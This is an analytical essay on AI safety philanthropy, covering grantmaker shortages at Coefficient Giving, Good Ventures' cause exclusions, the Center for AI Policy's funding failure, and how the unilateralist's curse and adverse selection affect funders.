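In the same post, Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

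Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, could not reconcile this with what he saw elsewhere. He named five organisations, among them Apollo Research and MATS, and thought each could use another $10 million in ways that Coefficient would consider net positive. SFF hires people for a month or two, sometimes including Alexander, and they direct millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do it too, or it is so hard that only experienced full-time staff can do it well, in which case SFF must be doing net harm and should stop.

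Muehlhauser replied that a group could have a funding gap even when his colleagues thought it was performing well, and gave four reasons:

- It may want a wider mix of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is harder to find.
- It could spend more in net positive ways, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
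- It may be waiting in Coefficient's queue for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate.

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of evaluators. The first is a shortage of other people's money, and the second is a correct refusal by Coefficient's standards. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups and didn't say how common each reason was. His answer therefore makes Alexander's observation compatible with a staff shortage, but doesn't show how many of the gaps a bigger staff would close. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to which applicant, but nobody replied. With that information, SFF could fund good groups that were only waiting in a queue.

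Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five projects Alexander named, most of them within the past year. They are therefore poor examples of rejected projects, and at most they were underfunded.

Muehlhauser said he sometimes had specific information that made him doubt SFF's decisions, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. He also said most of his team's new staff time would go into strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, only responds to applications.

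That reply answers Alexander's dilemma fairly well. Choosing among established groups is easier than creating new ones, so part-timers can choose well even while Coefficient lacks people to create new groups. The dilemma was also too strict, since hurried evaluators can make more mistakes than careful ones and still do good overall.

But the reply weakens the case that new hires would get more good proposals funded. If they spend most of their time designing organisations and finding founders, the queue of applications may hardly shrink. Coefficient could still hire part-timers to clear the renewals and expansions its own staff have no time for. Another reader, David T, noted that other fields routinely use outside reviewers to relieve this kind of bottleneck. Coefficient's closed call did allow for advice from outsiders, but nobody in the discussion explained why it doesn't use them on a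 larger scale.

### Are there really too few grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He extrapolated from an earlier estimate to get about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, and he assumed there were 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for fewer than three organisations. He argued that the real load should be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and because renewing a grant to a group like MATS shouldn't take long.

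A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied in a personal capacity that the figure of 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. According to cb, some renewals were quick, but others took longer because grantmakers helped with plans and hiring, and creating new organisations took a lot of time. Abramovitch replied that nearly everyone on Earth could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them, so a ratio based on that number had no obvious limit.

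His own ratio counts people already employed, so it doesn't show how many applicants are waiting and leaves out most of the work that causes delays. Evaluators also have to assess the applicants they turn down. The LTFF received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263, so it had to read more than three applications for every grant. It also made many short grants to individuals, each of which needs a decision but supports only one person.

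Abramovitch's argument about talent was better. He thought grantmakers were, on average, more talented than the people they fund, and suggested that some of them should run projects themselves if Coefficient has money and can't find enough good projects. Muehlhauser acknowledged in a footnote that founders were scarce too, but argued that grantmakers could produce more of them by searching for longer, and that much of his team's success had come from people outside its usual networks. Grantmaking is clearly a better use of a talented person than founding one organisation if a grantmaker can recruit several good founders a year, but Abramovitch is probably right if it takes a year to recruit one. We again lack the evidence about active grantmaking that would tell us which is the case.

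Scher sorted the possibilities by whether money and strong applicants were each plentiful. He thought that in 2026 money was plentiful but applicants who were obviously strong were not. A commenter, Jay K, thought there might be plenty of both. Even then, Jay K explained, a funder couldn't simply lower its bar and approve grants faster, because donors restrict what their money may pay for, some grants could damage the funder's reputation, and the legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size.

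That last problem puts small projects at a particular disadvantage. A commenter on Wentworth's post calculated that Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. If every grant took the same amount of work, an hour of work at Open Philanthropy moved about 34 times as much money as an hour at the LTFF. The commenter suspected that a well-known organisation might therefore find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF.

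### Why not investigate less, or hire more?

Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't make its investigations less thorough. The answer depends on how many more mistakes staff would make if they worked faster. Suppose 100 promising proposals are waiting, and half meet Coefficient's standard for funding. Staff could investigate 40 thoroughly and judge 90% of those correctly, or investigate 80 quickly and judge 80% of those correctly.

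| Approach | Good projects funded | Good projects lost | Weak projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 18 | 32 | 2 |
| Quick | 32 | 18 | 8 |

The quick approach makes more errors per decision but funds 14 more good projects, because most of the good projects lost under the thorough approach are ones that nobody examined. It also funds six more weak projects. The quick approach is better overall unless the average weak grant loses more than about 2.3 times what the average good grant gains. A funder therefore has a reason to be slow if it fears serious harm from bad projects, but not if it expects most of them only to waste money.

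Hazell answered Buhl in late June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before, though he admitted that this didn't fully address the question. Coefficient Giving reported that it later shortened its investigations, partly so that each grantmaker could complete more of them, and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar. Its staff evidently agreed that at least some of the earlier thoroughness wasn't worth the time it took.

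Critics also asked why a funder so short of people didn't hire more of its applicants. Coefficient had extended the deadline for its spring 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied. But according to a rejection email that one candidate posted in June, it received over 1,500 applications for grantmaking and senior generalist roles across its work on catastrophic risks. Robi Rahman had asked why it didn't make an offer to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but often found too few people above its bar, which it kept high partly because managers' time was also scarce. Rahman replied that it should then hire more managers.

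The shortage of evaluators is real, but it is partly Coefficient's own choice. Coefficient picks grantmakers much as it picks projects, by choosing a few from a large pool on limited evidence. A large pool doesn't prove that many of the applicants or proposals are good, but Coefficient must still turn away many people who would have done the job well. The loss is greater if each could have moved $30 million in a year. Hazell thought Coefficient had probably hired too slowly. In 2025, Mendel cited "diffuse long-term negative effects" as a reason his team wouldn't seriously lower its bar, but he conceded that it might have the balance wrong.

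### The position in late 2026

Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It has also started Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, especially among the staff of AI companies. Coefficient thinks the field now has more promising projects than people who could carry them out.

Coefficient Giving's rapid growth shows that a shortage of evaluators limits how many grants it makes more than how much money it gives. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. Two of its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and two others recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Coefficient had funded both groups before. The Redwood recommendation is more than seven times the total of BlueDot's 1,276 small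 grants. Coefficient could therefore commit its billion dollars and still have nobody free to read a proposal from two researchers it has never met.

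## Are some kinds of project turned down whatever their merit?

Funders turn down some proposals that they would refuse even if they had plenty of money and enough staff to read them. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, has said he would rather lose some valuable projects than keep funding certain kinds of work. Critics think the exclusions go much further and have pushed out many of the people who created the field.

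A funder can turn down a project whatever its merit because the law limits what a foundation may pay for, and obeying the law is not a mistake. A donor may also not want to support that kind of work, perhaps because the donor and the applicant have different values. Some funders fear for their reputation, which leads to a mistake only if they overestimate the damage. Evaluators may also overlook people outside their own networks, or undervalue work that doesn't fit their theory of how to reduce the danger, and these blind spots come closest to what Woods had in mind.

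### What the law allows

American tax law restricts private foundations such as Good Ventures more tightly than other charities. A foundation may pay for research on AI policy, and it may support the general costs of a charity that does some lobbying. But it owes a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, which means trying to get particular legislation passed or defeated. No charity may support or oppose a candidate for office. Groups that want to lobby without limit usually register under section 501(c)(4), and their donors get no tax deduction.

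These rules restrict the foundation's money more than its donors' own. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated in late 2025 that Good Ventures held about $10 billion and that Moskovitz had another $11 billion in personal wealth. He can legally spend his personal money on lobbying or election campaigns, but funding lobbying costs a donor more after tax. A donor who saves $350,000 in tax by giving $1 million to a charity would save nothing by giving it to a 501(c)(4) group, so the second gift would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to be equally worthwhile. A donor can therefore hold a lobbying group to a higher standard than a think tank without misjudging its merit.

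### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. It said the work it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India, and 5% of that would be about $30 million a year across all causes. Good Ventures expected its total giving through Open Philanthropy to keep growing.

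Open Philanthropy's announcement did not list everything affected. Readers worked out that Good Ventures was leaving wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and "digital minds", meaning research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. It was also withdrawing from parts of the rationalist community, a movement centred on the forum LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and was early to worry about AI. Berger apologised to the grantees who lost support. He said his staff had wanted to explore digital minds, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. A good project in that field might therefore have met the staff's standards and still had no chance of funding from their main donor.

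Good Ventures said its leaders wanted to support fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had enough time and energy for. Habryka suspected that this was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna mainly wanted to avoid work that might hurt their public image. Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because his attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all more limited than his capital. He had long considered insect welfare but wasn't convinced that it deserved effort he could spend on chickens, cows or pigs. He also feared that work on digital minds would make people think that concern about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

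Some readers suggested that Moskovitz give the money to an independent body and let it take the blame. He had once proposed this himself, but he no longer thought it would work. In 2019 his foundation had made a grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for the district attorney, but people in the city held Moskovitz responsible.

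At first Moskovitz tried to avoid individual grants that might cause trouble. He found that his impressions at the time of a grant didn't predict which ones would, so he excluded whole areas instead. He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

Good Ventures therefore excluded some kinds of project regardless of merit, and Moskovitz knew that some of them were probably good. Most of these refusals reflect a difference of values. Moskovitz understood what the projects could do but was unwilling to accept the burdens they placed on him. He may still have misjudged those burdens. Habryka thought that unusual ideas had attracted other large donors to the field, including Jaan Tallinn, and that dropping them would lose more support than it saved. Moskovitz found this hard to believe. Another commenter pointed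 out that most of the previous year's bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping. Moskovitz agreed that the criticism would continue, but he still wanted less of it.

The 5% figure also understates the effect on AI safety groups. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, said it could no longer get money even for its AI safety work. He thought Good Ventures was blacklisting people for their ideas and associations, which is very different from ceasing to fund a cause. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and needed a broad rule. A broad rule will exclude some harmless projects that the donor would have been happy to fund, and refusing those is a mistake even by the donor's own standards.

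On 1 October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures would consider work on digital minds after all. It was also open to more right-of-centre AI policy and to a few smaller areas, such as research on long-range strategy, case by case. Berger didn't expect this to change much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then. Still, groups in those areas had spent more than a year without access to the field's largest donor.

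### The list of people who could not get funding

Later in 2024 Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy might no longer want to fund any of the organisations he had been excited about. He named ten, including his own and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the earliest work on alignment. He added 13 people who had shaped the field, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy now wanted grantees who would never say anything strange or embarrass Moskovitz. He thought it would not tell grantees this, but would give them less and less money until they understood.

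Habryka warned that he was speculating, and most of his list was guesses about what would happen if these people applied. He later narrowed the claim, saying that many of them could get a grant, but not for the work they considered most important.

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), answered such complaints that November in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that outsiders can't tell from a refusal why a project was turned down. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about something fundamental, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He added that his colleagues also showed proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists. In the past year they had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from these donors, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding.

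Habryka replied that this was a small part of the total, and guessed that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own team. According to Berger's figures, other donors provided about a fifth of the money across all causes in 2025, so they had become a more substantial alternative to Good Ventures. But Muehlhauser acknowledged that these donors turn down most of what his colleagues recommend to them.

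Some of Habryka's guesses can now be compared with what happened.

| On Habryka's list | What is known |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years |
| Alignment Research Center | It had avoided the money because of conflicts of interest; Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy would fund it again if it had good uses for more |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Moskovitz helped fund the first round of its Lightcone Commons in 2026 |
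| Long-Term Future Fund | Closed in August 2026 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Had already closed in April 2024 |
| John Wentworth | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant in 2026, then withdrew it |

Habryka was wrong about Redwood, though he had marked that guess as especially uncertain. The other rows are harder to score. Moskovitz's money for Lightcone Commons is mostly for other projects, although Lightcone keeps a fee of up to 3%. It is still a striking change, because in 2024 Moskovitz wanted nothing more to do with the community of Habryka, Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, all of whom Manifund lists among the evaluators.

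Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, in 2022. He took their later exclusion as a sign that it had become afraid of controversy. But it had also raised its bar sharply in 2023, and one commenter noted that it had only two people making technical safety grants, so it wasn't funding much technical work of any kind. Either the higher bar or the small staff could have led it to stop funding many of the same people without any prejudice against them. Moskovitz's comments confirm that Habryka's explanation is right for some people on the list, but outsiders can't tell how many.

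### Right-of-centre policy groups

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. In his November post, Muehlhauser said that AI policy work aimed at conservatives was urgent and neglected, and that his team regularly recommended it to several funders. A reader pointed out that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders.

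Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy but far narrower than Habryka had claimed, and that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans. The October 2025 announcement that Good Ventures was opening up to a wider range of right-of-centre work fits his account, since it implies that Good Ventures had previously been unwilling to fund some of that work.

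Muehlhauser doubted that the restriction had done much harm, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such groups, and his team had searched for years and found only a few that met the standard for funding. Habryka thought the funders had partly caused the shortage. A conservative who expects the largest donor to say no is unlikely to leave a good job to start an AI policy group, and so will never appear among the rejected applicants. We would expect the search to find few groups whichever of them is right, so its result doesn't settle the disagreement.

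The reader who asked about Good Ventures thought donors were entitled to refuse work that conflicted with their values, but that such a dominant donor should say so openly. Someone who knows the main funder won't support their work might take a well-paid job and fund it themselves. Openness seems a fair standard, and Good Ventures didn't meet it at first. Its preference was legitimate, but people planning their careers had to learn about it from a reply to a comment.

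A narrow range of organisations can limit donors as well as applicants. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that a few groups dominate AI safety advocacy in Washington and mostly follow the same strategy. His example is a 2026 draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have applied a version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI nationwide, in exchange for overriding many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

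Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doesn't blame the groups for choosing a strategy. He worries that new donors who would accept such a compromise will find almost nobody to fund. He thinks this is partly because the best-connected groups raise money most easily, which makes them even better connected. Funders could make few errors on the applications they see and still end up with a field that leans heavily one way.

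### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict rules on advanced AI. Its founders included Thomas Larsen, who had called for a lower funding bar in the 2023 Facebook discussion, and Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran it. In spring 2025 Green-Lowe asked the public for donations because the large funders had declined to support CAIP. He later published several of their replies.

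Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But it doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and believed the money would do more elsewhere. It also said its bar for 501(c)(4) groups was especially high, because their work was sensitive and the tax rules made money for such work scarce. Longview said CAIP was doing good work but that it knew of too many promising opportunities for its donors to fund them all. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe he was worried that, to gain influence, CAIP would blur the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity.

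Readers of the appeal had doubts too. Larsen, one of the founders, had left in spring 2024, less than a year after the group began. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the time available, and preferred research and writing. One reader thought donors shouldn't abandon a working organisation because a founder had lost faith in it, and Green-Lowe agreed. Another said outsiders couldn't know whether a lobbying group was offending officials or crowding out better groups, and that the funders' refusals counted against CAIP. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted that criticism if any funder had made it.

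CAIP could no longer pay its staff and had stopped work by June 2025. Five funders had turned it down, including Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Their rejections are stronger evidence about CAIP's merit if they judged it independently. If each had a 50% chance of missing a good project, and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. If they all relied on the same few people, the chance could be close to 50%. One SFF evaluator told Green-Lowe that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were.

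The higher bar for lobbying groups was a legitimate limit. Open Philanthropy also doubted CAIP's political skill, but it gave too little detail for outsiders to check that judgement. Green-Lowe disagreed with the funders about what the field needed. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. If he was right, the funders may have been undervaluing advocacy as a whole.

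One commenter, who was more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, described a similar bias. The commenter had seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain people who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly about the danger, usually because it thought they were too inexperienced. The commenter thought it had made this tradeoff badly, but conceded that it had probably prevented harm in some cases.

### Would formal criteria help?

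Green-Lowe ended a series of seven posts in June 2025 by arguing that AI safety grantmakers lack both experience and method. To check their experience, he read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the staff who made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a philanthropy outside effective altruism. The closest match had spent a decade as a chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money.

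Green-Lowe left out staff who worked on other causes. Longview, for example, employed Carl Robichaud, who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation and could advise his colleagues. Online profiles can also omit jobs. But Green-Lowe sent the post to all five funders a week before he published it, and he said none of their corrections changed his main point. So the gap in experience is probably real, though his census can't show that it led to worse grants.

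Green-Lowe's second complaint was that the funders did not score applications against written criteria. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges used a public scoring sheet. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Open Philanthropy publishes considerations for its AI governance grants, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them "holistically". Green-Lowe couldn't tell how CAIP had done on any of them.

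The grantmakers Green-Lowe spoke to gave several defences. One feared that applicants would chase the targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe responded with examples from other foundations. The manager added that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. Another grantmaker had hoped to estimate how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to do well.

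Green-Lowe answered the first objection by proposing to score the quality of meetings as well as the number, and to let funders overrule the total if they wrote down why. That is sensible, but reductions in risk are harder to count than apartments. Scoring sheets would make evaluators treat similar applications more alike, which should reduce random error, but they wouldn't remove a bias that the evaluators share. If a funder awards 60 points for research and 10 for influence on Congress, a group like CAIP will lose however carefully the funder adds up the score. With a scoring sheet, though, CAIP could see those points and argue that influence on Congress should get more.

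Green-Lowe went further and argued that funders who can't estimate a grant's effect even roughly should prioritize every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. But if nobody can estimate the value of individual projects, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about which category is best.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

Several evaluators assess applications to SFF separately, which should make its decisions depend less on one person's prejudices. In 2026, however, some applications that its evaluators wanted to fund got no money.

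According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the fund's grant rounds, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it arranges. It may refuse to arrange one, most likely because it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. Manifund reports that SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

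SFC asked nine outside organisations, all of which it had funded or worked with before, to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. The four that agreed to be named were the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC at first told its evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants, then said the opinions were only advice and that its own staff had been confused. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged the process had caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

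A lack of money doesn't explain these refusals, because the round's recommendations totaled $63 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate. SFC has not said how many applications it blocked, but it was at most the 35 that the panel reviewed, which is less than a third of the number of grants that went ahead.

Groups in the same field are well placed to notice that a project could do damage. They may also compete with it for money, or share a view of which tactics are respectable. SFC keeps the groups' opinions private so that they can speak freely, which makes it harder for a rejected applicant to answer a rival's criticism. Whether the refusals were mistakes depends on how harmful the projects would have been, and SFC and its evaluators evidently disagreed about that.

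The 2026 round was also the first with two donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists only Tallinn, and Moskovitz joined him a year later. SFC describes the objections as its own and expects to refuse more grants if AI causes more turmoil, so the new caution doesn't seem to come from Moskovitz, despite his earlier comments about responsibility.

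On 3 October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced three days earlier for John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who had reported the shortage of money in 2023. According to Manifund, SFF said it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that the donors would not pay the rest of the money. He had already received a smaller, faster grant from the same fund. SFF gave no sign that it had changed its mind about his research, so this was a decision about whom the donors were willing to support.

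## How many rejected projects would do harm, and do more funders let them through?

Woods advised rejected applicants to keep asking until somebody said yes. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy objected that "a substantial fraction" of the applications she had seen rejected seemed harmful in expectation, though "very far from all" of them. She meant longtermist projects, which aim to protect the long-run future and include work on pandemics as well as AI. If she is right, some applicants who keep asking will eventually find a funder and do harm.

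### What harm could a safety project do?

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes screening out work that might greatly speed up AI progress, because this would leave less time to prepare. The fund also worries about "safety-washing", in which a project makes dangerous AI look safe and people relax.

Policy projects can damage relationships that other groups need. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund set a much higher bar for projects that deal directly with policymakers, fearing that they might promote bad policies, make AI safety a partisan issue, or convince officials that people who worry about AI are incompetent. A weak group can also hinder a better one that arrives later and feels obliged to work through it. One critic thought funders exaggerated these dangers, arguing that bad proposals rarely become law because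 so many lobbyists, officials and politicians have to accept them first.

Other harms depend on the applicant's character. Someone with poor judgement might publish information that helps people build weapons. The Long-Term Future Fund has turned down applicants over credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or mistreatment of colleagues.

Small projects may also cause harm collectively, even if nobody would notice the harm from any one of them. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a commenter involved with MATS worried that many little-known grants from FTX's Future Fund had added to the hype about AI and made later outreach harder. Another commenter thought funders should worry less about such risks, because there might be only months left to secure a halt to AI development. The first commenter replied that vague campaigns could provoke opposition to better ones, and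 that work on specific, verifiable safety standards was going well enough to be worth protecting.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who expected little harm, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate how the most optimistic person decides what happens when any one of several people can act alone. The more people there are, the more likely at least one of them is to badly overestimate the value of a harmful idea.

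If each of N funders has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their errors are unrelated, then:

chance that at least one funds it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten funders each independently have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

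In practice the risk is probably lower, because funders who share advisers tend to make the same mistakes.

The curse is also worse for mildly harmful projects than for disastrous ones. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate as the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A project worth −1 will look good to a single evaluator 16% of the time, to at least one of four about half the time, and to at least one of ten 82% of the time. A project worth −3 will look good to at least one of ten evaluators only about 1% of the time. Funders should therefore catch most of the worst projects, unless the worst harms are also the hardest to foresee.

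### When any funder can say no

The same arithmetic applies to good projects if every funder has a veto. If a good project needs approval from five funders, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

A veto can be informal. Some people who sought Long-Term Future Fund grants for policy work heard that an unnamed person had vetoed their project. One applicant pointed out that if several advisers object to different things, the fund's bar becomes much higher than any one adviser's. The fund's managers replied that they generally funded a project if one of them was excited about it, and that they rarely consulted more than one or two outside experts. But they acknowledged that in policy and biosecurity, an expert's negative opinion would probably stop a grant. If a fund consults two such experts, and each independently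 objects to 20% of good projects, it will reject 36% of them.

The next table compares four rules for five funders. Each funder has a 5% chance of approving a harmful project and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Harmful projects funded | Good projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen funder decides | 5% | 20% |
| Any funder can approve | 23% | 0.03% |
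| Any funder can veto | Almost none | 67% |
| Majority vote | 0.1% | 6% |

### Possible remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and several ways to apply it. Under this principle, people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. Woods thought her scheme would help with this, because donors who had been giving without knowing what others thought could now warn one another. But discussion takes time, some information is too dangerous to share, and people often still disagree afterwards.

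Funders can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. A funder who wants to back a project everyone else has refused should assume its estimate is the highest and work out what the project is probably worth on that assumption. In the simplest version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each funder should require an estimate of at least 0.54 if there are two funders and at least 1 if there are four.

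Most AI safety funders already do something similar without intending to, because a funder with a high bar approves a harmful project only if it greatly overestimates the project's value. When new money lowers the bar, funders lose some of this protection, so they need to check more carefully for harm as their budgets grow.

Finally, funders can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by vote or by following an existing rule or institution. If a vote is impractical, they can try to predict how one would go. In the paper's simulations, majority voting did nearly as well as perfect knowledge.

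AI safety funders don't have enough staff for each of them to evaluate every proposal. A commenter on the 2023 exchange suggested that three randomly chosen evaluators screen each application instead, and that a funding network withhold it only if all three think it harmful. With the error rates in the table, such a panel would stop 86% of harmful projects and less than 1% of good ones.

If Woods was right that informed people rarely agree that something is harmful, votes will stop few projects. A majority might then favour each of the projects Zabel had in mind, but those projects could still be harmful, since the majority might know less than the funder who objected.

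### Adverse selection

A donor who hears of a promising AI safety project should ask why it still needs money. Good projects often find a funder quickly, while risky ones keep applying after other funders have examined and declined them. The projects still seeking money are therefore worse than average, an effect called adverse selection.

Suppose 70 good projects and 30 harmful ones are looking for money. Four funders consider them in turn, and each has enough time and money to review and fund every project the earlier funders rejected. As before, each funds 80% of the good projects it sees and 5% of the harmful ones.

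| Funder | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Harmful share of its grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Second | 11.2 | 1.4 | 11% |
| Third | 2.2 | 1.4 | 38% |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 1.3 | 74% |

All four funders are equally careful, but the later ones have worse projects to choose from. The second funder still does good overall unless the damage from a harmful project is about eight times the benefit from a good one. The fourth does good overall only if the damage is less than about a third of the benefit.

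Adverse selection is much weaker if the first funder was too busy to examine most projects. If it had examined only 20 of the 100 projects, chosen at random, 34% of those left for the second funder would be harmful, barely more than the original 30%. A refusal by Coefficient in 2026, when it was short of staff, is therefore weaker evidence against a project than a refusal after a full investigation.

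A Long-Term Future Fund manager has described disguised versions of several real cases. An academic proposed what sounded like a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the fund that such work was already common. Another application had several endorsements, but the managers couldn't tell how the work would differ from ordinary research to make AI more capable. In a third case, another funder warned that it seriously doubted a project leader's competence in a sensitive field.

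Many of the described projects later got money from other funders or private donors. Some donors said they backed a project because the Long-Term Future Fund was sure to fund it and they could fund it faster. In several of those cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

But one of the cases was a false alarm. The manager was concerned about an applicant's history and began investigating, then learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. As far as the manager could later tell, none of the feared problems appeared. The manager took this as an example of the harm too much caution can do. The good outcome doesn't prove that the concerns were unreasonable, since a project with a one-in-five chance of going badly will usually go well.

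### Why funders keep their reasons private

A new donor could avoid many mistakes by knowing why earlier funders rejected a project, but those funders usually don't give their reasons. Often they learned them in confidence. Public criticism can also hurt someone with much less power than the funder, and people might not apply if they risked a bad review. The manager who described the disguised cases also worried that other funders would treat one person's opinion as fact.

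Individual grantmakers have little reason to speak up, because they gain nothing from criticising an applicant who may resent it. It would also take extra work, since a grantmaker can stop investigating once a project is clearly below the bar but needs to know much more before calling it harmful. One commenter noted that after brief reviews, someone could be confident that about a quarter of applications were harmful without being confident about any particular one.

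Secrecy makes it hard for another funder to interpret a refusal. The first funder may have found a serious problem, but it may also have never looked at the project, rejected it for bad reasons, or had a good reason that doesn't apply to anyone else. A cautious donor will avoid all these projects, including the good ones, while a bold donor will fund some that others know to be dangerous.

Applicants also lose out when they aren't told why they were rejected, because they can't correct a false rumour or fix a weak plan. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, acknowledged that the fund rarely gave feedback to people it rejected. One of its managers once wrote detailed comments for an applicant but was persuaded not to send them, and later thought this was probably right. One reader was uneasy about funders telling one another things they wouldn't tell the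 applicant, and proposals for shared databases of reviews raise the same problem.

### Would it be better to fund everything?

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, doubted that adverse selection deserved much of his organisation's effort. He compared AI safety funding to investing in early-stage startups, where missing one huge success matters more than backing 99 failures. Others replied that grants, unlike investments, can do harm beyond the money lost. Chen agreed that this mattered, but thought the case for worrying about adverse selection depended on how the best projects compare with the worst.

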